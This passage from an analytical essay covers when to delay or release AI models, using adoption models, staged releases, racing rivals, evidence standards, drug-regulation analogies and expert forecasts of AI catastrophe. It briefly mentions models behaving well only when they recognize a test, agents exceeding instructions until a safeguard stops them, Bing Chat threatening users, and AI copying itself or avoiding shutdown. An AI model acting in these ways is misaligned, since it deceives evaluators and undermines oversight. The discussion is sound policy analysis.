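If sectors could always switch back to the old technology, each should adopt the new one as soon as it was more productive. Because some cannot, Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, starting where the potential damage is smallest and speeding up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for every sector, they can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous uses until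 the risk is low.

The model also implies, surprisingly, that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when most of the benefits are far in the future, a short delay loses only a small fraction of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, arguing that many misuses can come to light without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the probability that people find out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so they learn nothing if nobody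 adopts it.

Suppose that adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology does damage of 5, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 20%. When people learn from use, the payoffs in Gans's model give the following results:

| Can adoption be reversed? | Adopt fully | Adopt partly | Do not adopt |
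|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Below 32% | Never | Above 32% |
| No | Below 12% | 12% to 23% | Above 23% |

(Two formulas in Gans's draft would put the upper limits at 46% and 27%, but adoption near those limits has a negative expected payoff in his own model.)

When adoption is reversible, it can be right to adopt a technology that will probably lose money at first, because it brings two periods of benefits if it is safe but only one period of damage if it isn't. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn favours caution below 20% and a limited trial just above it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of this work for general readers, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried to begin with.

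Neither assumption fits every kind of harm. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model finds weaknesses in software, but they probably can't measure its effects on schools or elections there. Gans's case is also stronger for models that behave well whenever they recognize a test. But he assumes that full adoption for one period reveals any harm with certainty. That is reasonable for a steady harm such as lower exam results, but not for a rare catastrophe, which may not happen in the first year and may be impossible to undo if it does.

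### Staged release as a way to learn

Suppose the developer in the release case tries a staged release, giving a tenth of its users access for three months while it does the same safety work. This keeps a tenth of the benefits that a delay would lose, so waiting costs $90 million. Suppose the staged release also carries a tenth of the risk of a full release, or $28 million in expected harm. If the developer learns that the model is severe, it holds the model for another three months, as before.

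| Plan | Cost of waiting | Harm during the first three months | Later harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, nothing learned | $100m | None | $140m | $240m |
| Staged release, nothing learned | $90m | $28m | $140m | $258m |
| Staged release, type of model learned | $110m | $28m | $80m | $218m |
| Delay, type of model learned in the laboratory | $120m | None | $80m | $200m |

A staged release is worse than an ordinary delay if the developer learns nothing from it. If it reveals the type of model, it is $22 million better than the delay, but laboratory tests that revealed the same thing would be better still. The developer should therefore use a staged release for questions that it can't answer in the laboratory.

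The result also depends on who the first users are. If the first tenth of users accounted for more than about 18% of the total risk, perhaps because criminals were especially keen to sign up, the developer would do better to delay. It can reduce that risk by admitting only trusted organizations, but then it won't learn how criminals would use the model.

A developer learns very little from the absence of harm during a staged release, so that alone is a poor reason to widen access. A severe model has only a 1.2% chance of causing the harm in that time, compared with 0.05% for a mild one. Three months without the harm would lower the probability that the model is severe from 20% to 19.8%. To learn more, the developer has to look for more common events that point to the same danger, such as attempted misuse, or cases in which the model exceeded its instructions and a safeguard stopped it.

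### When uncertainty favours a pilot

Tewari's model, published in September 2026, describes a company considering adopting AI in its own business. The company can deploy a full system now, run a limited pilot, or wait a year to see how much the technology improves. A full system earns money at once, but the company can use only part of the later improvement because it has built its operations around the older version. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the staff learn skills that remain useful.

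More uncertainty about future progress makes both the pilot and waiting more valuable, but doesn't change the value of deploying now. Suppose the company can spend $2 million on a system next year. If the system is certain to be worth $2 million, the right to buy it is worth nothing. If it is equally likely to be worth $1 million or $3 million, the company buys only in the second case and gains $500,000 on average. A company that has already committed to the system gets one worth $2 million on average in both cases.

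A pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. In one of Tewari's examples, where a deployed system captures a fifth of later improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117 in the model's units, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the system captured four-fifths, full deployment would be the best choice, at 0.358. These numbers are illustrations, as Tewari says, and do not come from data on real companies. Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI and may profit from the trends he describes.

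The model includes only the company's own gains and losses. The most the company can lose from a pilot is what the pilot cost, but when a developer tries out a dangerous AI system on its first customers, the harm to other people has no such limit. The argument for pilots therefore applies to an AI release only if the developer can keep the early harm small. Tewari also advises deciding in advance which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot, and this advice is easier to apply to AI releases.

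### Rivals that will not wait

The models so far have a single decision-maker, or one planner for the whole economy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy AI that would give the winner a decisive advantage. It predicts that both may be willing to deploy even when each expects to be worse off for doing so.

Suppose two rivals are competing for a prize worth $100 billion. Deployment costs $10 billion and carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each rival $2 trillion. The first to deploy has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $100 billion − 0.1 × $2,000 billion − $10 billion, or −$120 billion. The other wins nothing but still suffers from any catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −$200 billion. Each would rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

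A rival faces the same expected cost from the catastrophe whether it deploys first or second, so that cost cancels out when it compares the two. In the example, each rival wants to deploy first if the prize is worth more than $11 billion, however terrible the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only if the prize is above $233 billion, and for both rivals together only if it is above $456 billion. Tan calls the range from $11 billion to $233 billion the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the prize must then be larger to justify the risk.

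Tan assumes that a rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system if the developer waits, which makes r zero in the break-even rule. The conclusion depends on that assumption. If each rival could be sure that the other would stop, it would compare −$120 billion with zero and stay out. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the rivals choose before the race starts, and mutual restraint is stable if the expected catastrophe is costly enough. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which may be true of a race for military dominance but doesn't describe a market in which several AI companies sell competing products.

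Developers' confidence in their own safety work makes the race worse. Suppose a developer believes its system has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival's has a 15% chance. Avoiding the extra five percentage points of risk is worth $100 billion to the developer, so it would want to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Its rival may likewise believe its own system is the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

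Tan proposes two remedies. Each developer could put up a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. In the example, the deposit would have to be $4 trillion to remove the problem completely. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still help. The rivals could also agree to share the prize. If the loser received about 49% of it, neither would deploy before doing so was worthwhile for both together.

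If inspections showed how far each rival had got, a developer with a clear lead could slow down safely. Bostrom thinks a pause that uses up some of the leader's lead has fewer dangers than a government ban, partly because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before training its next model would fit within a lead of a few months. The waits of two or three years in Bostrom's basic model would not, so a developer that wanted to wait that long would need its rivals to wait too.

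## How strong the evidence must be, and who must supply it

A regulator that orders a delay will have to justify it with evidence, and a developer that wants permission to release may have to do the same. How much evidence each needs depends on the break-even probability and on what people believed beforehand.

### From a threshold to an evidence bar

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 2% probability is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

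The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the hypotheses are that releasing now would cause the harm and that it would not. By Bayes' theorem, people who learn the evidence should multiply their earlier odds, or prior odds, by this factor. To bring someone exactly to the break-even probability, the evidence needs a Bayes factor of

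threshold odds / prior odds

The first outside group starts at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. It should favour delay only after seeing evidence that is at least 999/49, or about 20, times more likely if release would cause the harm than if it would not. The second group starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The same calculation gives 19/49, which is below 1, so this group needs evidence against the harm before it favours release.

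| Forecast | Prior odds | Default | Evidence needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside group, 0.1% | 1 to 999 | Release | 20 times likelier if release would cause the harm |
| Developer, 2.8% | 1 to 35 | Delay | 1.4 times likelier if it would not |
| Second outside group, 5% | 1 to 19 | Delay | 2.6 times likelier if it would not |

The last column gives each forecaster's evidence bar, the strength of evidence needed to move a decision away from its default. The two outside groups accept the same costs and the same threshold but have opposite defaults, and they may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. For example, a finding that is 10 times as likely if release would cause the harm as if it would not would raise the first group's forecast to 1% and the second group's to 34%, and the first group should still release.

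The threshold odds are the cost of delaying a harmless model, $100 million, divided by the cost of releasing a harmful one, $4.9 billion. If the harm would cost $20 billion instead of $10 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the first group would need evidence only 10 times likelier if the model is harmful than if it is harmless.

The developer's own test supplies weaker evidence than its error rates suggest. It flags severe models eight times as often as mild ones, but even a severe model has only a 12% chance of causing the harm. At the developer's forecast, a flag is therefore only about three times as likely if release would cause the harm as if it would not. Even proof that the model was severe would have a Bayes factor of only 4.7, so no result of this test could reach the 8.7 that a developer with a private threshold of 20% would need.

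### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that this judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves that question.

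The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pressed the usual objection in 1956, that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave others to act on them. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks Rudner's defenders have never refuted Jeffrey.

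Jeffrey's division of labour is a sensible aim for a release decision. Forecasters estimate p, and the people who answer for the consequences estimate the costs. If forecasters raise p out of caution, the cost of a mistake is counted twice. For example, a forecaster who believed p was 1.4% but reported 2.8% would cause the developer to delay, with an expected loss $30 million higher than releasing.

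But the division can't be complete, because scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives the example of a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the livers of the female rats on three occasions:

| Reading of the same slides | Rats with tumours, no dioxin | Rats with tumours, middle dose |
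|---|---|---|
| Original study, 1978 | 9 of 86 | 20 of 50 |
| For the US Environmental Protection Agency, 1980 | 16 of 86 | 27 of 50 |
| For the paper industry, 1990 | 2 of 86 | 9 of 50 |

The difference between the dosed and undosed rats was 35 percentage points in the 1980 reading and 16 in the 1990 reading. Seven pathologists did the 1990 reading and settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. Douglas argues that pathologists risk too little regulation if they class every doubtful growth as harmless, and too much if they class every one as cancer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because the more heavily dosed livers showed other damage that an expert could recognize.

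People who grade the logs of an AI evaluation also have to classify doubtful cases, such as an agent that tried a forbidden action and then stopped. They can report the result under both a strict and a lenient reading, so that whoever decides on the release can see how much the result depends on the reading.

### What drug regulators require

By convention, drug regulators apply the same standard of evidence to every disease: a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of leading to the approval of a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what limit the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should set to minimize the expected harm to patients. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

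Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had explained the method in a working paper with the same title. They assume that a drug either has a certain benefit or has none and causes side effects, and they give each possibility a 50% probability. Approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07 on a scale where death counts as 1, an estimate that comes from national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. Rejecting a useful drug costs each patient the severity of the disease, which they calculate as

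(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

The trial itself also has costs. Some participants take a useless drug, and if the drug works, each extra participant delays it for everyone else. The method finds the number of participants and the pass mark that together give the lowest expected cost. The working paper's results for four of its 25 diseases are:

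| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Their formula for the pass mark is equivalent to an evidence bar. The FDA should approve a drug if the trial results are at least this many times likelier for a drug that works than for one that doesn't:

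prior odds that the drug is useless × (cost of approving a useless drug / cost of rejecting a useful one)

With even prior odds, the bar for a pancreatic cancer drug is 0.07/0.71, or about a tenth, so the FDA should approve the drug unless the results are more than 10 times as likely if it is useless as if it is useful. For prostate cancer the bar is 1.4, so the results must slightly favour the drug. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug has a bar of about 3 for every disease. With even prior odds, that bar is right only if approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as rejecting a useful one.

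The prior also matters a good deal. If a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working before the trial, instead of 50%, the optimal probability of approving a useless drug would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the FDA sees confidential data from the whole industry and could form better priors than 50%. They also suggest that a board of patients could advise it on how to weigh approving a useless drug against rejecting an effective one.

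FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) presents the study as evidence that the FDA is far too conservative, because newspapers report the victims of bad approvals while people who die waiting for good drugs lie in "an invisible graveyard". In the working paper, that holds for 20 of the 25 diseases, but the conventional standard is too lax for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. According to the statistics blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach the guidance proposes for designing Bayesian trials still follows the convention of calibrating them to the chance of approving a useless drug.

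A single standard of evidence for every AI release would have the same fault. A forecaster who gave a 0.1% probability of harm should release in the worked case. But the break-even probability was about 0.015% under the first set of assumptions about a $1 trillion epidemic, so the same forecaster should delay until there is evidence that would be about seven times as likely if release would not cause the epidemic as if it would.

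### Show harm or show safety

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Arguments about AI releases mostly use one of three standards: delay only if someone shows harm, release only if someone shows safety, or delay if nobody can rule out harm. Applying any of these standards requires a numerical threshold for how probable or improbable harm must be.

If showing harm meant showing that it is more likely than not, as in a civil lawsuit, the developer would release even a model it knew to be severe, because the probability of harm would be only 12%. A 50% threshold would be right in the worked case only if the harm cost $400 million instead of $10 billion. A standard suited to disputes between two parties over past events is therefore a poor one for rare and very costly harms.

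*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the opposite burden for training the most advanced models. Companies would first have to notify the government of a planned training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps obtain approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The run would not go ahead unless regulators could be assured that the risk was low enough.

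Developers would probably argue for approval with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces the method to industries such as aerospace and nuclear power and notes that leading AI developers have adopted it in their safety policies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) questions whether it suits a technology that changes so quickly. A safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on one could create a false sense of safety about severe, unpredictable failures. The paper also raises the question of how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk more consistently, so that outsiders can compare them.

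"Safe enough" also needs a numerical threshold. If it means a probability of harm below 2%, the standard gives the same answer as the break-even rule. If it means below 0.1%, the developer of a model with a 1% probability of harm would have to accept a delay costing $100 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm.

### When nobody can rule out harm

The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI used similar words about hacking in 2026. "Could not rule out" is true whether the probability is 40% or 0.001%, and it would remain true however many tests a company ran.

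Suppose testers run n independent trials and the harm never happens. If the true rate of harm were q per trial, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The testers can exclude, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%, which for large n means any rate above about 3/n.

| Rate of harm to exclude | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
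| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| Any rate above zero | No number is enough |

These rates are per trial, but the 2% threshold applies to a whole release. If people would use the model 10 million times in ways that could lead to the harm, the rate per use must be below about 1 in 500 million to keep the total risk under 2%. Showing this by repetition alone would take about 1.5 billion clean trials, all closely resembling real use. A developer therefore needs another kind of argument, for example that the model lacks a skill the harm requires.

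Taken literally, the standard also sets no point at which delay should end. Three months of work halves the developer's risk, and another three might halve it again, but the risk never reaches zero. Even a mild model has a 0.5% probability of harm, and delaying one for three months raises the expected loss by $75 million.

A usable version states both a probability and a confidence level, such as "delay unless we are 95% confident that the probability of harm is below 2%". In the worked case, the developer must be 95% confident that the model is mild before releasing it. Its confidence starts at 80% and rises to 94.7% if the model passes the test. It would still have to delay, even though its mean forecast would then be only 1.1% and releasing would have the lower expected loss.

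The confidence level that matches the break-even rule here is 87%, because a 13% chance of a severe model gives a mean of exactly 2%. If severe models had a 50% probability of harm instead of 12%, the right level would be 97%. The conventional 95% has no special claim, for the same reason that 2.5% has none in drug trials. Before the cost of the test, the standards compare as follows:

| Standard | After a pass | After a flag | Expected loss |
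|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only if harm is more likely than not | Release | Release | $280m |
| Delay unless 87% confident that the probability is below 2% | Release | Delay | $206m |
| Delay unless 95% confident of the same | Delay | Delay | $240m |
| Delay unless harm is impossible | Delay | Delay | $240m |

### Who should supply the evidence

The developer has the model, the logs and the staff who built it, so it can usually produce evidence more easily than anyone else. Whether it will do so depends on who bears the burden of proof. If others must show harm, a developer that wants to release gains nothing by looking for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report possible design flaws by email, because an opposing lawyer could use the messages in court. If the developer must show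 safety, it has a reason to test, but also to choose tests that its model will pass.

A regulator has to allow for this. Suppose the developer in the worked case could run its test up to five times, with independent results, and report only a pass. Two-thirds of severe models would pass at least once. A regulator that knew this should put the probability of harm after a reported pass at 2.2% instead of 1.1%, and should still require a delay. Requiring developers to register their tests beforehand and report every result would restore a pass's value as evidence.

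Developers may also judge their own evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which a company compiles a report on its safeguards and an internal group decides whether those safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. An independent assessor would have less reason to be lenient, but would need enough access to the model to find what the developer had missed.

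The side that wants a delay should also have to provide evidence. The break-even probability depends on how effective the delay would be, and a regulator that can't say what the developer would fix in three months has no basis for estimating that effectiveness at 50%. The developer should provide evidence for its figure for the cost of waiting, which it has an interest in overstating.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

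The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice Karnofsky described between premature and late rules. The dilemma arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while researchers need time to collect evidence about the systems' effects.

Casper and colleagues argue against holding regulation to a very high standard of evidence, mainly because the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and many have taken money from the industry. Tobacco companies and opponents of climate policy used calls for more research to delay regulation for years, and Casper and colleagues warn that AI companies may do the same.

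They also warn against relying on a record without accidents. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes without a failure rule out only failure rates above 28%, with 95% confidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They consider poor understanding a reason to adopt process regulation, but accept that it can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. They therefore do not conclude that governments should impose strict limits at once. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Some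 companies may object to the paperwork, or fear that it will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised many of these measures, and that stricter rules would follow only if policymakers found the new information persuasive.

The break-even rule supports the distinction. In the worked case, a reporting requirement that cost $1 million and removed 5% of the expected harm would be worthwhile at any probability of harm above 0.2%, a tenth of the threshold for the delay. But a compulsory delay is substantive regulation, so this argument supports it much less strongly.

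The case for demanding evidence first is strongest for such costly measures. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to leave existing rules unchanged until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He is right that regulators should measure marginal risk, since a delay cannot prevent harm that other systems would cause anyway. But he also places the whole burden of proof on those who want new rules, which does not follow from the need to measure marginal risk.

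Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose, and that its proposed milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when policymakers had met them. The ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. In a later article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) say that policy should also help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to speed up the work. Both sides therefore want governments to help produce evidence, but they still differ over what governments should do about a risky release before that evidence arrives.

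In that situation, waiting for proof is itself a decision. At the stakes in the worked case, a policymaker who minimizes expected loss and lets the release go ahead is treating the probability of harm as lower than 2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this reasoning for the largest risks, arguing in their book *AI Snake Oil* that a probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate it. If they are right, nobody can calculate an evidence bar for such a catastrophe, since the formula needs prior odds.

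## How far forecasters disagree and whether their numbers can be used

Even well-informed people disagree widely about the prior odds needed to set an evidence bar. The two outside groups in the release case differ by a factor of 50. Forecasters of the worst outcomes from AI still differed by more than that after weeks of argument.

### A tournament on threats to humanity

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, on subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half of the participants were experts on one of these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy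 on short-term questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the participants' forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert's forecast was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The experts disagreed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower one. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had never seen the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

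### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work only on that subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, because the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts worried about AI. Everyone forecast the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

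| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Median hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | 31 |

The gap narrowed only a little, and the arguments may not have caused even that. Six of the worried experts lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

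The gap between 0.12% and 20% is poor evidence of how far experts disagree in general, because the institute chose participants for their disagreement. It found the worried ones through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about such risks is common. The project is better evidence that discussion can do little to narrow a disagreement this large.

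### Which questions explained the gap

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would alarm the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, while a negative one would reassure the worried experts, because several more years would have passed without these abilities appearing. The median pair of one sceptic and one worried expert disagreed by 22.7 percentage points. The gap would shrink to 21.5 points on average, weighting the two possible answers by how likely each participant thought them, so about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

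The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offers a reason why no question did more to narrow the disagreement. If people expected one answer to make them agree, they would already disagree less. The worried experts would also learn most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from AI systems caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, hardly mattered to either side.

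These measures show how far an answer would move a belief, but a decision about delay depends on whether the answer would move the belief across the break-even probability. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying call for the same policy, because both are far too high. For that person, most of the disagreement had no bearing on what to do. Disagreement does matter when the break-even probability lies between the two forecasts. For example, the three-month pause before superintelligence broke even at a risk of about 0.4%. If the forecasts for 2100 are read as the risk from a launch, the sceptics' 0.12% would favour launching and the worried experts' 20% would favour the pause.

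Much of the remaining gap was about timing. Both sides gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried experts gave a 40% probability that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, after humans arrived.

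### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Both studies predate most of today's AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its scenarios include a slow one, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

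| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts could agree with every figure in this table and still differ on the overall risk by a factor of five or more if one expected slow progress and the other expected rapid progress.

Superforecasters are more worried about smaller harms than their extinction forecasts might suggest. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. At the median, both experts and superforecasters placed a quarter of that risk before 2031, which implies a probability of about 16% by then for the experts.

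*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from 272 experts surveyed in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments took no new precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate for "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5%.

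This is hard to reconcile with a 16% chance of any event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some of the difference arises because Saeri and colleagues report means and LEAP reports medians. Their definition of catastrophe also included harms, such as the collapse of democracy, that the LEAP question left out. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how closely the experts agreed, and individual estimates could be much further apart.

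*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in LEAP's forecasts as a whole, about half of the variation comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A decision-maker who consults a single expert, even a candid one, will therefore see only about half of the variation.

How a survey words its question can matter more than whom it asks. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, cites an experiment the institute ran on the general public. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It later showed people from the same group some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million,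 which is 600,000 times lower. Experts might be more consistent than the public, but any panel forecasting a rare harm should probably answer in both forms. If the answers differ this much, the panel does not have a usable forecast.

### What the accuracy checks found

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly:

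| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' accuracy gives little reason to trust their higher risk forecasts more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The correlations between accuracy and views of the long-term risks were all close to zero, so these records cannot be used to decide whose extinction forecast to believe.

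### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops a developer from publishing its model's weights restricts everyone who would have used them, and it owes those people a justification. A probability alone is not a justification, so the forecaster has to be able to explain it.

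Most explanations for a forecast are inductive, meaning they rely on similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The comparisons are looser in politics. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit to other failed negotiations or to forced currency conversions. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons to the extinction of animal species and to the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

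Forecasters can sometimes use theory when they lack close precedents. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and physics relates the energy of an impact to its frequency. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no such theory exists for either.

Even plentiful data may not be enough to estimate the chance of an event far larger than any in the data. A study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found that the number of deaths followed a regular statistical pattern. titotal extends that pattern to the death of all humanity and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. If the plotted line curved very slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

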